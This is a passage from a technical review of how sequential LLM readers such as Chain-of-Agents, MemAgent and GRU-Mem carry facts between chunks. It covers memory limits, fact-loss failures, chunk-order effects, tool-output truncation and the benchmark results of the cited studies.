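The simplest strategy is to store some of the bits and guess the rest. For 100 bits and an error rate of 10%, this means storing 80, because the reader guesses wrongly on half of the other 20. Better encodings spread the errors over all the bits. Ambainis, Nayak and colleagues proved in *Dense Quantum Coding and a Lower Bound for 1-way Quantum Automata* that such encodings can come close to the limit for long inputs. For 10,000 bits and the same error rate, the minimum is about 5,310 bits, and their construction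 needs fewer than 100 more.

Reversing the chunks removes the need for nearly all of this memory. If the index comes first, the reader stores a number up to 100, which takes 7 bits, then reads the random bits and keeps only the one it needs. Liang and colleagues reduce the memory to a single bit by showing the reader the index in a preview next to the first chunk, so the memory doesn't have to hold the index.

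In the Varn Bridge example, the register of engineers corresponds to the random bits, and the chapter on bridges corresponds to the index. A real register is more predictable than random bits, since a reader can guess that an engineer with a Norwegian name was born in Norway. The bound therefore applies only to the part of the text that the reader can't predict.

### The median and random order

A classical result about the median compares the worst possible input order with a random one. Munro and Paterson (1980), in *Selection and Sorting with Limited Storage*, considered a program that reads N different numbers from a tape and can compare only the numbers it has in storage.

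To find the Kth highest of N numbers in one pass, the program needs room for K + 1 numbers. That means two for the maximum, but about N/2 for the median, the number in the middle. With a million numbers, any of the first half million could still be the median, depending on how many of the later numbers are higher. A program that has to succeed in every order therefore can't discard any of them.

If all orders are equally likely and the program may fail on a small fraction of them, it needs memory proportional only to the square root of N. For a million numbers, that is 1,000 times a constant that depends on the acceptable failure rate, compared with half a million to guarantee success in every order.

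The program keeps a block of numbers around the current median and counts the discarded numbers above and below it. When a new number falls inside the block, the program inserts it and drops a number from one end to keep the two counts balanced. If the numbers arrive in random order, the difference between the counts drifts like a running tally of coin flips, and after N steps it is typically about the square root of N. A block of roughly that size will probably still contain the median at the end. If the numbers arrive from lowest to highest, every new number falls above the block, so the program finishes with the lowest numbers in storage, far from the median.

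Random order helps here because the early numbers are a fair sample of the later ones. Shuffling a document wouldn't necessarily help a sequential reader, because the register of engineers would be as likely to come before the chapter on bridges as after it. Random order may not help with all numerical tasks either. Andoni, McGregor and colleagues (2008), in *Better Bounds for Frequency Moments in Random-Order Streams*, conjectured that it gives no advantage in estimating frequency moments, which are sums of powers of the number of times each item appears.

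### Order as a problem of probability

The tasks above have exact right answers and memories measured in bits. To describe order in Chain-of-Agents, where the memory is prose, Gupta and colleagues use probabilities. Their starting point is a model that could reason over all the chunks together. Its answers would follow the distribution

P(a | q, x_1:N)

which is the probability of each answer a, given the question q and all N chunks. The aim of a sequential reader is to come as close to this distribution as possible.

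Let the chunks have fixed numbers, and let π be the order in which the reader receives them, so that π(i) is the number of the chunk that arrives at step i. The memory after that step is M_i^π, and the reader's answer is a^π. Two assumptions then let the memory stand in for all the past chunks:

P(M_(i+1)^π | x_π(1:i+1), M_i^π) = P(M_(i+1)^π | M_i^π, x_π(i+1))

P(a^π | x_π(1:N), q, M_N^π) = P(a^π | M_N^π, q)

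The first is incremental sufficiency, which means that once the current memory and the next chunk are known, the earlier chunks make no difference to the next memory. The second is answer sufficiency, which means that once the final memory is known, the chunks make no difference to the answer.

As written, the equations require very little. A worker receives only the old memory and the new chunk, so earlier text can influence it only through that memory. Even a worker that wrote the same useless word every time would satisfy both equations. Gupta and colleagues interpret them much more strongly, taking the first to mean that the memory contains all the information required for future updates, and the second to mean that the final memory contains everything needed for the answer.

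To express the stronger claim about the answer, one can replace the reader's own answer a^π with Y*, the answer that the full text supports:

P(Y* | x_1:N, q, M_N^π) = P(Y* | M_N^π, q)

If this were exactly true in every order, the final memory would always be as useful as the whole text. Provided that reordering the chunks didn't change the text's meaning, a manager that made full use of that memory would give the same distribution of answers in every order, so changing the order couldn't improve them.

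Chunk-order effects therefore appear only when real models fall short of the strong assumptions. Gupta and colleagues call the assumptions "modeling abstractions rather than guarantees of actual LLM behavior". On their project page, they add that all orders would be equivalent in an idealised limit, and they express the shortfall of a real reader as

E(π) = KL(P* ‖ P_π) = Σ P*(y) log2(P*(y) / P_π(y))

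Here P* is the full-text distribution, P_π is the distribution that the reader produces with order π, and the sum runs over all possible answers y. KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two distributions are identical and grows as they differ more. The logarithm is base 2, so the result is in bits.

Suppose an ideal model that read the full text would answer "Tervik" with probability 0.9 and something else with probability 0.1. If a model that reads the chunks in one order gives "Tervik" a probability of 0.8, the divergence is about 0.05 bits. If it loses the birthplace when reading them in another order and has to guess, giving "Tervik" a probability of 0.25, the divergence is about 1.37 bits.

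The project page also claims that this divergence is always above zero in practice because real models have finite capacity. That doesn't follow from limited memory alone, since a reader that counts storms loses nothing despite its tiny memory. No one can normally calculate the divergence, because the ideal distribution is unknown. The formula defines what a good order should achieve, and the researchers use similarity between chunks to guide the search for one.

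### Capacity and selection

Bounds on memory matter in practice only if the memory is small relative to what the reader may need. Guo and Guo (2026), in *Agent Memory as Rate-Limited Filtering*, give an upper limit for written memories. A memory of at most B tokens, chosen from a vocabulary of V possible tokens, can hold at most

(B + 1) × log2(V) bits

With a vocabulary of 131,072 tokens, this comes to about 17,400 bits for a memory of 1,024 tokens and 136,000 bits for one of 8,000. Readable prose holds far less information, because most sequences of tokens are gibberish. But at Anthropic's figure of 400 tokens per page, 1,024 tokens is about two and a half pages and 8,000 tokens is about 20. Most multi-hop questions need only a few facts, which would fit in either memory.

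A memory can therefore lose a fact even when it has room for it. Guo and Guo observed this with simulated logs in which entries granted, withdrew or restored a service's permission to use a resource. They asked Qwen2.5-14B to keep a ledger of the current permissions and rewrite it after every 16 entries. After 256 entries, answers based on the ledger were no more accurate than chance. The final ledgers used 171 of the 256 tokens allowed, but they mentioned the permission in question in only 8 of 80 runs. The model had dropped entries it treated as inactive, and those entries never reappeared in the ledger.

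The model understood the log when it saw one line at a time, interpreting 35,743 of 35,744 lines correctly. When a program applied those interpretations with a fixed rule, the same model answered from the resulting record with 80% accuracy. Limited capacity may still have contributed to the failure. A complete ledger might not have fitted, because there were 24 possible pairs of service and resource, and Guo and Guo report about 20 tokens per entry for their own records. But there was enough unused space for about four more entries.

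The rule for choosing what to keep can matter more than the amount of space. Suppose a log contains 21 entries that alternately grant and withdraw the same permission, and a memory keeps two of them because they resemble the question. All 21 resemble it about equally, so resemblance can't identify the latest. Guo and Guo proved that any rule that ignores the order of the entries has an error rate of at least

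1/2 − b/(m − 1)

on pairs of logs that differ only in the order of the last two entries. In this formula, b is the number of lines kept, not bits, and m is the number of entries about the permission. With two lines out of 21, the error rate is at least 40%. A memory that keeps only the latest entry makes no errors.

A model can choose what to remember much more easily if it knows the question in advance. Arora and colleagues point out that a model that sees the question before the document may need to remember only one fact, while a model that sees the document first has to be ready for any question. Chain-of-Agents gives every worker the question, so a worker looking for a birthplace can ignore opening dates and storms.

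A reader that has the question still can't tell whose birthplace it needs if the name comes in a later chunk. The bound on delayed relevance and the supplier example both assume that the reader has the question. Such cases seem to be common. In random samples from three sets of multi-hop questions, *CoEM* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that between 32% and 44.5% of questions involved evidence whose relevance became clear only later.

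*CoEM* also compares two earlier sequential readers, MemAgent and GRU-Mem, which were trained to choose what to write in memory. GRU-Mem can leave its memory unchanged when a chunk adds nothing useful. On HotpotQA, MemAgent filled much more of its memory than GRU-Mem but had a lower average F1 (78.7 against 80.6) on the smaller of two models. In another test, Li and colleagues rearranged the passages so that 128 chunks separated a fact from the passage that made its relevance clear. The best score among three earlier systems was 49.2, compared with 75.4 on inputs of the same length in ordinary order. The memory limit was 1,024 tokens in both cases.

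The missing fact may be as small as a date, as in a MemAgent run that Liang and colleagues chose as an illustration. The question was when the author whose novel became the film *Here We Go Round the Mulberry Bush* was born. MemAgent stored Hunter Davies's birth date at chunk 11 of 23, but dropped it at chunk 16 after reading an entry about the nursery rhyme of the same name. When chunk 22 identified Davies as the author, MemAgent no longer had the date, and its final answer was wrong.

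A single birth date would easily fit in memory, but nothing in the register of engineers indicates which date will be needed later. The model could store every engineer's birth date, as long as there aren't too many. If each entry takes 10 tokens, a memory of 1,024 tokens has room for about 100. The model could therefore read a register of 40 engineers before the chapter on bridges and keep all their dates. With 1,000 engineers, it would have to drop most of the dates, possibly including the one it needs.

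## How does evidence get lost between chunks, and can training prevent it?

Chain-of-Agents depends on whatever an ordinary model puts in its summaries. A model can also learn by trial and error which details tend to matter later. *MemAgent* (Yu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) trained a sequential reader this way, and several later systems build on its design.

### How MemAgent learns what to keep

MemAgent follows the same basic procedure as Chain-of-Agents, replacing its old memory with a new one at every chunk. Each call fits in about 8,000 tokens, with 5,000 for the chunk and 1,024 each for the question, the old memory and the output.

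The training method is reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task many times and becomes more likely to repeat what it did in the better attempts. For each question, the model reads the whole input 16 times, usually writing somewhat different memories each time. A run gets a reward R of 1 if its final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The training program then calculates

A = R − (average reward of the 16 runs)

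and applies A to every memory update in the run as well as to the answer. If four of the 16 runs succeed, the average is 0.25. Every update in a successful run counts as +0.75, which makes the model more likely to write something similar, and every update in a failed run counts as −0.25. Nobody has to label the facts that belong in the memory.

This reward is crude. If a run stores the right fact at one chunk and drops it five chunks later, both updates get −0.25. The model can learn the difference only because, over many runs, storing the fact leads to success more often than dropping it does.

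Yu and colleagues made 32,768 training questions from HotpotQA, each with about 200 Wikipedia articles totaling roughly 28,000 tokens. They removed questions that a small model could answer without the articles. A second stage of training added harder documents of up to 60,000 tokens.

The main test used 128 new questions, with inputs ranging from 50 to 6,400 articles. The 14-billion-parameter version of MemAgent answered 80.5% of the questions correctly at 7,000 tokens and 71.1% at 3.5 million, which required about 700 memory updates. A version of the same base model with a million-token window, reading everything at once, fell from 60.2% at 7,000 tokens to zero at 896,000. This baseline is weak by 2026 standards, but MemAgent's small decline is still notable because it was trained on inputs of at most 60,000 tokens.

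The longer inputs contained more irrelevant articles, but the number of facts needed for an answer stayed the same, so the test measures how well MemAgent can carry a few facts through a lot of unrelated text. MemAgent did much worse on LongBench v2, a set of 503 multiple-choice questions about many kinds of long input. Liang and colleagues measured 29.0% accuracy for the 7-billion-parameter MemAgent and 30.4% for a model of the same size that read everything at once. Guessing among the four options would give about 25%.

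### What training and memory size changed

Without the training, the same procedure still did better on long inputs than giving the base model the whole input at once, but its accuracy fell substantially as the inputs grew. On LongBench-QA, a group of five question sets with shorter and denser texts, the untrained procedure raised scores only slightly or lowered them. With training, the average for the 7-billion-parameter model rose from 34.7 to 48.2. Most of MemAgent's advantage on these sets therefore comes from learning what to write.

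A larger memory did not help when Yu and colleagues raised it from 1,024 to 4,096 tokens while keeping the combined size of the memory and the chunk fixed. The chunk shrank to 1,928 tokens, so the model had to make about 2.6 times as many updates. The average score on LongBench-QA fell from 51.0 to 48.5 for the larger model and from 48.2 to 45.3 for the smaller one. The drop could come from the additional updates or from the difficulty of managing a longer memory.

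The researchers also tested whether MemAgent forgets facts that arrive early. They split the evidence for each question into two groups and tried five arrangements of the groups in the input. Average accuracy was two to three points higher than with random placement when one group was at the very beginning and the other at the very end. No arrangement lowered the average by more than about 0.1 points.

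This is good evidence that the trained model can retain a fact it has recognised as useful. But the experiment varied the distance between the facts, not whether the connecting fact came first or last. Earlier sequential readers did much worse in the *CoEM* test, where a fact's relevance became clear only 128 chunks later. Distance seems to do much less harm when the model can already identify the fact as relevant.

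### Never written, or written and dropped

A fact can fail to reach the answer in several ways. The model may never write it down, may write it and later drop it, may distort it, or may keep it and still answer wrongly.

Gupta, Gowaiker and colleagues (2025), in *COSMIR*, show two of these failures on one question. They ran Chain-of-Agents on *Great Expectations* with the characters renamed and asked where Kiara and Carter first met before they became roommates. In the first chunk, Kiara fights an unnamed "pale young gentleman" at Miss Kiley's house. A much later chunk identifies him as Carter.

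In one run, the system left the fight out of its first summary and wrote that the text didn't mention Carter. In another, it included the fight in the first summary but dropped it from the second. Each summary could be up to 8,000 tokens long, and the system used only a few hundred words, so it had room to include the fight. The researchers observe that models tend to write very short summaries even when they have space for more.

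Training does not remove this problem. MemAgent was asked to name the younger brother of a guest star in "The Hard Easy", an episode of a cartoon series. At chunk 143, the model read that Brian Doyle-Murray is Bill Murray's older brother, but it labelled this "not directly relevant" and did not add it to its list of facts. At chunk 215, it read that Doyle-Murray was a guest star, but by then it no longer had his brother's name. Its list still included a racing driver's younger brother, who was irrelevant to the question.

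In the example from *Preview-Guided Memory*, MemAgent stored Hunter Davies's birth date and then dropped it. The date stayed in memory for four updates after chunk 11 and disappeared at chunk 16, before chunk 22 showed that the question was about Davies. MemAgent answered 24 February 1936 instead of the correct date, 7 January 1936.

Liang and colleagues gave the same text to their own reader, which receives short outlines of neighbouring chunks while it updates its memory. It kept the date and answered correctly. It also read only two chunks between chunks 11 and 22, while MemAgent read ten, so it had fewer chances to drop the date. The comparison is one illustrative pair of runs. Their reader always took the most likely continuation, whereas MemAgent sampled at random from likely ones, so another MemAgent run might have kept the date.

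*Look Back to Reason Forward* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that can retrieve earlier versions of its memory. This could bring back Davies's birth date, which the model had written down and then lost, but not a fact it never wrote down.

### Distorted, or kept and misused

A memory can also turn a true fact into a false one. In one example, MemAgent had to find the headquarters of the company that had employed the singer Sachin Warrier as a software engineer. The company was Tata Consultancy Services, in Mumbai, but MemAgent identified it only near the end. Until then, any company could have been the right one, and the model collected the headquarters of pizza chains, tour operators and a car-parts manufacturer.

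At chunk 289, the model read that Tata Consultancy Services had its headquarters in Mumbai. It began appending this to a memory that was already full, and the output limit cut the entry off before the city. By chunk 317, the memory contained a line about headquarters in Faridabad that didn't name the company. The model took this line to be about Tata, so when it read at chunk 433 that Warrier had worked for Tata, it concluded that the answer was Faridabad.

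This failure happened partly because MemAgent stores facts that might matter later. In a successful run that Yu and colleagues also print, the question was where in New York a film's director was based. MemAgent stored a music production team based in New York before it had any information about the director, in case the team turned out to be relevant. Yu and colleagues describe this as a useful skill that the model learned in training. It is a sensible way to handle latent evidence when few facts match the question, but it fills the memory when hundreds do. Training can't completely remove this difficulty, because the bound on delayed relevance implies that no rule for choosing what to keep can identify an unpredictable fact before the clue to it arrives.

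The model can also distort evidence while reading it. Gupta, Gowaiker and colleagues asked Chain-of-Agents how a character called Marianne died. In the text, a horse refuses to jump a fence and throws him. The summary attributed his death to a broken heart after the loss of his wife, a theme of the surrounding chapter.

In other cases, the final memory contains the right fact but the model still answers incorrectly. MemAgent was asked for the population of the "country" where Brown State Fishing Lake lies. The expected answer was 9,984, the population of Brown County in Kansas. The final memory contained that figure, but the model answered with the population of the United States. Yu and colleagues attribute this to a bias towards the model's first interpretation. However, the question's writer probably meant "county", and the model answered the question as written. Automatic scoring still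 counts this as the model's mistake.

### How many facts survive

Single runs can't show how common each kind of loss is. Liang and colleagues counted how many of the facts that HotpotQA marks as necessary were fully present in the final memory. They used 128 questions, with 323 such facts in total, at five input lengths. The table compares MemAgent with two versions of their own system, one that reads every chunk and one that reads only the chunks a trained selector chooses. All three had a memory limit of 1,024 tokens.

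| | 28,000 tokens | 112,000 tokens | 896,000 tokens | Average of five lengths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facts kept: MemAgent | 67.5% | 70.6% | 60.1% | 65.5% |
| Facts kept: previews, every chunk | 82.7% | 87.9% | 86.7% | 86.3% |
| Facts kept: previews, selected chunks | 80.8% | 86.4% | 86.7% | 85.6% |
| Correct answers: MemAgent | 79.7% | 75.8% | 75.0% | 75.8% |
| Correct answers: previews, every chunk | 82.0% | 80.5% | 68.8% | 75.0% |
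| Correct answers: previews, selected chunks | 82.8% | 81.3% | 75.0% | 78.8% |

The share of facts MemAgent lost grew slowly with input length. After an input of 28,000 tokens, which takes about six updates, a third of the facts were missing. After an input of 896,000 tokens, which takes about 180 updates, the share of facts kept was only 7.4 percentage points lower. If repeated rewriting caused that whole decline, and the facts were spread evenly through the text, each update would destroy only about 0.1% of the facts in memory. Most of the missing facts were therefore probably never written to memory in full or disappeared soon after. The Davies date, which lasted for four updates, fits this pattern.

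Keeping more facts did not reliably produce more correct answers. The preview-guided reader that read every chunk kept about 21 percentage points more of the facts than MemAgent, but their average accuracy was almost the same. At 896,000 tokens, MemAgent and the selective reader both scored 75.0%, even though one kept 60.1% of the facts and the other kept 86.7%.

Part of this may come from how preserved facts are counted. A memory that keeps only the birth date from a sentence may still support the right answer without fully preserving the fact. A model may also have learned some answers in earlier training. The systems use differently trained models to write the final answer, so one may answer better from an incomplete memory than another does from a complete one.

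### How much of the problem is memory

Liang and colleagues also examined 135 wrong answers from the selective reader and traced 63 of them to a particular stage. Eight of the 63 errors arose in the selector, 22 (35%) in memory updates and 33 (52%) in the final answer.

The system answered 640 questions, 128 at each of five lengths. If perfect memory updates had corrected all 22 answers, accuracy would have risen by about 3.4 percentage points. Perfect use of the final memory would have corrected up to 33 answers, raising accuracy by at most about 5.2 points.

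These estimates leave out the other 72 wrong answers. Memory updates would account for 16% of all errors if they caused none of those 72, and 70% if they caused all of them. The audit shows that losing facts between chunks is not the only serious weakness, but it leaves open which weakness is largest.

The split is also for a system that keeps many more facts than MemAgent, so memory losses probably explain a larger share of MemAgent's errors. However, the two systems have similar accuracy, which is some reason to doubt this.

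Better memory can improve this reader's accuracy only so much. At 112,000 tokens, accuracy rose from 81.3% to 87.5% when the researchers gave the reader only the chunks with the necessary evidence. One answer in eight was still wrong, even though the reader made far fewer updates and saw no irrelevant chunks. Some of those errors may come from faulty questions like the one about the fishing lake.

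### Leaving the memory alone

When a chunk contains nothing useful, it is safest to leave the memory unchanged. *When to Memorize and When to Stop* (Sheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) builds this option into GRU-Mem. After reading a chunk, the model writes "yes" or "no" for whether the chunk is useful, then proposes a new memory. If the answer is "no", a program discards the proposal and keeps the old memory. The model can also stop reading once it has enough information to answer.

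GRU-Mem learns from more detailed feedback than MemAgent. Besides the reward for a correct final answer, it receives +1 for each yes-or-no decision that matches a label marking whether the chunk contains evidence, and −1 for each that doesn't. A run gets no penalty for stopping at the chunk with the last necessary fact, −0.75 for stopping earlier and −0.5 for stopping later.

The labels could help with latent evidence, because they reward the model for accepting a useful chunk even when nothing in the text so far shows why it is useful. In the Doyle-Murray example, the label would mark the chunk about the two brothers as evidence. But at test time the model has no labels and must still decide whether to accept a chunk before seeing the later ones.

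The table shows the percentage of correct answers, averaged over input lengths. In the task with several values, the model must find every number that belongs to a given word.

| Task and model size | MemAgent | GRU-Mem, reads to the end | GRU-Mem, may stop early |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, 7 billion parameters | 76.1 | 75.6 | 76.4 |
| HotpotQA, 3 billion parameters | 63.9 | 69.0 | 65.3 |
| Several values, 7 billion parameters | 81.7 | 95.2 | – |
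| Several values, 3 billion parameters | 36.3 | 59.5 | – |

The large gains on the task with several values make sense because the model has to add each number to its memory without losing the earlier ones. In a test with 512,000 tokens, MemAgent's memory soon reached its limit of 1,024 tokens, while GRU-Mem's grew much more slowly. The larger model gained almost nothing on HotpotQA, so unnecessary updates were apparently not what limited its accuracy on multi-hop questions.

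The Hunter Davies case supports the same caution. The preview-guided reader can also leave its memory unchanged, and it did so at chunk 16, where MemAgent lost the date. When Liang and colleagues forced it to rewrite its memory at that chunk, it still kept the date and again answered correctly, so keeping the date did not depend on skipping the update.

Early stopping mostly saves time. On HotpotQA, it cut the larger model's average time from 284 to 209 seconds, while MemAgent took 463. The saving depends on when the evidence arrives. In a test where all the evidence was in the first fifth of an 896,000-token input, GRU-Mem took 455 seconds and MemAgent 1,692, with similar accuracy.

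But stopping early can also make the model miss a fact, since it never reads the remaining chunks. The smaller model's accuracy on HotpotQA was 3.7 points lower when it could stop early. Early stopping is also unsuitable for a question that asks for every value, because any unread chunk could contain another one.

### Giving the memory a structure

*COSMIR* changes what the model writes without any training. Its memory has separate lists for open questions, facts from the text and conclusions drawn from those facts. Before reading, a planning call breaks the user's question into smaller ones, some of them broad so that the model also collects facts whose importance isn't obvious yet. For each chunk, the model extracts facts, draws conclusions and updates the list of open questions in three separate steps.

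For the question about Kiara and Carter, the planner added a question about Kiara's earlier encounters. This made the fight with the unnamed gentleman relevant, so the reader could record it and later connect it to Carter.

Gupta, Gowaiker and colleagues compared this system with Chain-of-Agents on three sets of questions about books and film scripts, using three models. *COSMIR* scored 0.9 to 3.1 points higher in all nine comparisons, but it needed three times as many model calls. The experiment doesn't separate the effect of the lists from the effect of the extra calls, so Chain-of-Agents might close some of the gap if it were given as many calls.

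In another experiment, Qwen3-14B extracted the facts and the much larger GPT-4.1 did every other step. The score on free-answer questions about novels was 42.8, compared with 50.7 when GPT-4.1 did everything and 40.8 when Qwen3-14B did. Weakening the extraction step alone therefore removed about four fifths of GPT-4.1's advantage. This agrees with the retention figures for MemAgent, where much of the loss seems to occur when the model first decides what to write.

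Despite its structure, the memory in *COSMIR* depends on order. When the list of facts exceeds its limit, a program deletes the oldest ones first, so an early fact is at greater risk than a later one. This holds at least until the model has used the fact to draw a conclusion, since the limit does not apply to the list of conclusions. In the Tata example, MemAgent's limit instead removed part of the newest entry, which was at the end of the memory.

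### Training one model to read in both ways

*QwenLong-L1.5* (2025), from Alibaba's Tongyi Lab, describes a model that can read a text in one call or, when the text is too long, read it in chunks with a bounded memory. Each time the model updates its memory, it also writes a short plan for what to look for in the next chunk. The system withholds instructions about the answer's format until the end so that they don't interfere with the reading.

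The developers found that training on both ways of reading at once was inefficient and unstable. They first gave the model three stages of reinforcement learning on texts it read in one call. They then trained a copy to manage memory, merged its parameters with the original's, and finished with another stage of single-call reading.

The table below shows the model's scores at each of these stages. The memory score comes from the MRCR task, where the model must reproduce one particular reply from a conversation, with inputs of 512,000 to a million tokens. The other column shows the average score on six benchmarks where the model read each input in one call.

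| Stage | Memory score | One-call average |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 4.2 | 61.9 |
| One-call training, stage 1 | 17.1 | 69.6 |
| One-call training, stage 3 | 12.7 | 71.6 |
| Memory training | 20.3 | 68.5 |
| Merged model | 21.7 | 71.2 |
| Final stage | 22.5 | 71.8 |

Memory training raised the memory score by nearly eight points but lowered the one-call average by about three. Merging the two versions recovered most of that loss and improved the memory score slightly.

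The memory score rose most in the first stage, by 12.9 points, before the model had practised with a memory. Better general reading and reasoning therefore helped the sequential reader a great deal, but the score fell during the next two stages of one-call training.

On the same MRCR inputs, the 14-billion-parameter MemAgent scored 3.1, although it did well on HotpotQA at similar lengths. MRCR is especially hard for a written memory because a summary loses points if it keeps the meaning of a reply but not its exact wording. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which read the whole input, scored 39.5, well ahead of the final *QwenLong-L1.5* in memory mode.

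On CorpusQA, whose questions require combining information from many documents, *QwenLong-L1.5* scored 20.7 at a million tokens and 14.3 at four million. The untrained model scored 15.3 and 9.5 with the same memory procedure. Training helped at both lengths, but the trained model still failed on most of these questions.

### When software cuts the text first

MemAgent lost the word "Mumbai" partly because an output limit cut off the end of its memory. The software around an AI agent can also cut a document short before the model sees it. When the agent uses a tool, such as a search function or a program that lists running processes, this software controls how much of the result reaches the model.

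*Context Is a Pipeline, Not a Window* (Sehgal, Panahandeh and Ezzati-Jivan, 2026) studied an agent that looks for the cause of faults in detailed Linux logs. The agent's software kept only the beginning of any tool result longer than a fixed number of characters. In 720 runs, it shortened 3,827 of 11,189 results. The model had ample room for the missing text, since the largest prompt used less than 6% of its context window.

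The tool always listed its data in the same order, so a fact's position in the result determined whether the model received it. When the software cut a result short, a list near the beginning reached the model in 99.3% of calls and one near the end in 4.7%. In one large result, the model received 30 of the 118 records in the early list and none of the 128 in the late one.

This is not a position effect, because the late records never reach the model, and better attention or memory training can't recover them.

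Likewise, the agent identified 40 to 55 of 60 faults when the evidence was in the early list, but 0 to 24 of 60 when it was in the late one. The two kinds of fault also differed in other ways, so Sehgal and colleagues ran a controlled experiment with the same recordings, model and tools, changing only how the software passed on the results.

With complete records, the agent found the cause in 14 of 15 runs, typically making 53 tool calls. With the cut, it succeeded in all 15 but typically made 68 calls. When the researchers reversed the order of the data, so that the cut removed the list containing the faulty process, the agent again succeeded every time, with 76 calls. The agent could still find this process because it was so active that it also appeared near the top of other tables.

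The result was different in a harder case, where the culprit was less conspicuous. The agent succeeded in three of six runs with complete records and in none of five with cut records. This suggests that cutting records can also cause wrong answers when the agent has no other way to find the culprit, but eleven runs are too few to confirm it.

Two of the seven agent frameworks that the researchers examined made the same kind of cut, shortening tool results purely by position. One kept the first 500 characters, and the other removed the middle of any result longer than 20,000 characters. A safer method removes whole records from each list but never the entire list. In a replay of 864 real results, a fixed-length cut damaged the format of every result that exceeded the limit, while removing whole records damaged none. However, the software has to choose which records to remove without knowing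 which one the agent will need, so that record can still be lost.

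## How much does chunk order change the answers?

Changing the order of the chunks can change many of a sequential reader's individual answers while moving its average score by only a few points, partly because gains on some questions cancel out losses on others. Answers also vary between runs that use the same order, so an experiment has to separate the effect of order from this noise.

### Forward, backward and random order

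Zhang and colleagues had workers read the chunks in document order, from last to first, or in random order. The workers ran on text-bison, an older Google model with a window of about 8,000 tokens. The experiment used three of the question sets described earlier, plus Qasper (questions about scientific papers), QuALITY (multiple-choice questions about stories and articles), QMSum (summaries of parts of meetings) and RepoBench-P (predicting the next line of a program). The scoring method varies between datasets, so scores are comparable only within a row.

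| Dataset | Average number of chunks | Document order | Reverse order | Random order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 2.35 | 53.62 | 51.83 | 56.05 |
| MuSiQue | 2.88 | 37.09 | 29.77 | 34.55 |
| NarrativeQA | 12.45 | 25.26 | 21.57 | 23.60 |
| Qasper | 1.12 | 37.17 | 36.60 | 37.42 |
| QuALITY | 1.31 | 65.42 | 62.80 | 64.60 |
| QMSum | 2.57 | 16.77 | 15.91 | 16.50 |
| RepoBench-P | 1.69 | 58.25 | 55.10 | 58.43 |

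Document order beat reverse order on all seven datasets. If order made no difference, that would happen about once in 128 experiments, so reading backwards probably does lower scores, even though some of the gaps are tiny. Random order also beat reverse order on all seven. It beat document order on three datasets, but only the gain on HotpotQA was larger than a fraction of a point.

Order can't matter for a text that fits in one chunk. Every text has at least one chunk, so an average of 1.12 chunks means that at most 12% of the Qasper texts had more than one. This explains why Qasper's scores barely changed. On QuALITY, at most 31% of the texts had more than one chunk. If the drop of 2.6 points came entirely from reversing the chunks in those texts, their scores fell by at least 8 points on average.

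The HotpotQA score is higher with random chunk order than with forward or reverse order, which seems partly due to luck. A text of two chunks has only two possible orders, so over many random draws its score should be halfway between its forward and reverse scores. HotpotQA texts average little more than two chunks. Those with three or more have other orders that might be better, but chance could also account for the gain.

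The largest drop, 7.3 points, is on MuSiQue, and a loss of continuity doesn't easily explain it. Reversing a novel puts effects before causes, but MuSiQue consists of separate Wikipedia passages that don't tell a continuous story. The prompt may have contributed, because it introduces the memory as a summary of the previous source text, which is untrue when the workers read backwards.

Gupta and colleagues tested newer models with chunks in document order and in query-similarity order, which puts the chunks most similar to the question first. The scores differed by less than four points in all nine comparisons, and similarity order scored higher in six.

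### Five orders or five repeats

Zhang and colleagues noticed that other orders sometimes gave better answers than document order, and they tried to exploit this by reading each text several times. They ran Chain-of-Agents in both directions, five times in document order, or in five random orders. They then combined the runs in three ways:

- **Vote:** the most common final answer wins.
- **Judge:** a language model picks the most reliable of the final memories and answers from it.
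- **Oracle:** a program scores every run against the reference answer and keeps the best.

The oracle measures how much a perfect choice among the runs could raise the score. It isn't a usable method because it needs the right answer. The table compares the oracle scores with those of a single run in document order.

| Dataset | Single run | Oracle, both directions | Oracle, five repeats | Oracle, five random orders |
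|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 53.62 | 62.12 | 67.07 | 75.73 |
| MuSiQue | 37.09 | 48.02 | 55.74 | 60.16 |
| NarrativeQA | 25.26 | 32.84 | 39.89 | 39.58 |
| Qasper | 37.17 | 46.37 | 52.74 | 52.22 |
| QuALITY | 65.42 | 71.80 | 80.40 | 79.80 |
| QMSum | 16.77 | 18.83 | 20.81 | 20.88 |
| RepoBench-P | 58.25 | 59.67 | 63.52 | 67.80 |

With five random orders, the oracle score on HotpotQA is 22 points above a single run. The oracle counts a question as correct if any of the five runs is right, so noise alone raises its score a great deal, and the 22-point gap doesn't measure the value of a good order. If a model answers a question correctly half the time, whatever the order, the chance that at least one of five runs is right is 1 − 0.5⁵, or about 97%. With a 20% chance per run, it is still about 67%.

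Repeating the same order five times also raises the oracle score. On HotpotQA, the score rises by 13.5 points, about 60% of the gain from five random orders. On MuSiQue, it rises by 18.7 points, about 80% of the 23.1-point gain from the random orders. On NarrativeQA, the repeats do slightly better than the random orders.

The difference between the two oracle scores measures the extra effect of order. A question that always fails in document order but succeeds in some other order can benefit only from reordering. The difference is 8.7 points on HotpotQA, 4.4 on MuSiQue and 4.3 on RepoBench-P, and no more than 0.6 in either direction on the other four datasets. Order therefore has an extra effect mainly on the two multi-hop datasets, where facts in different chunks depend on each other, and on code completion.

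A difference in temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model chooses each token, complicates this comparison. Zhang and colleagues set it to zero in every experiment except the five repeats. At zero, the model always takes the most likely token, so in principle all of the variation between the runs in random orders came from order and none from sampling noise.

The Qasper scores make that unlikely. At most 12% of Qasper's texts can be reordered, so it serves as an unplanned control for the other datasets. Even if every one of those texts went from a score of 0 to 100, the average would rise by only 12 points. The oracle over five random orders is about 15 points above a single run, so something other than order must have changed some of the answers. The Qasper oracle scores for repeats and random orders are also nearly equal, which suggests that the two sets of runs were about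 equally noisy.

The NarrativeQA result is more puzzling. Its texts have by far the most chunks, so order has the most opportunity to matter, yet random orders add nothing to the oracle score. Repeated runs over a dozen memory updates may already diverge so much that changing the order adds little variety. Shuffling a story also makes it harder to follow, which could offset any benefit from trying different orders.

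Voting and judging, the two practical methods, captured only a small part of the potential gain.

| Dataset | Vote, both directions | Judge, both directions | Vote, five repeats | Judge, five repeats | Vote, five random orders | Judge, five random orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 51.46 | 54.11 | 57.49 | 57.17 | 58.29 | 59.17 |
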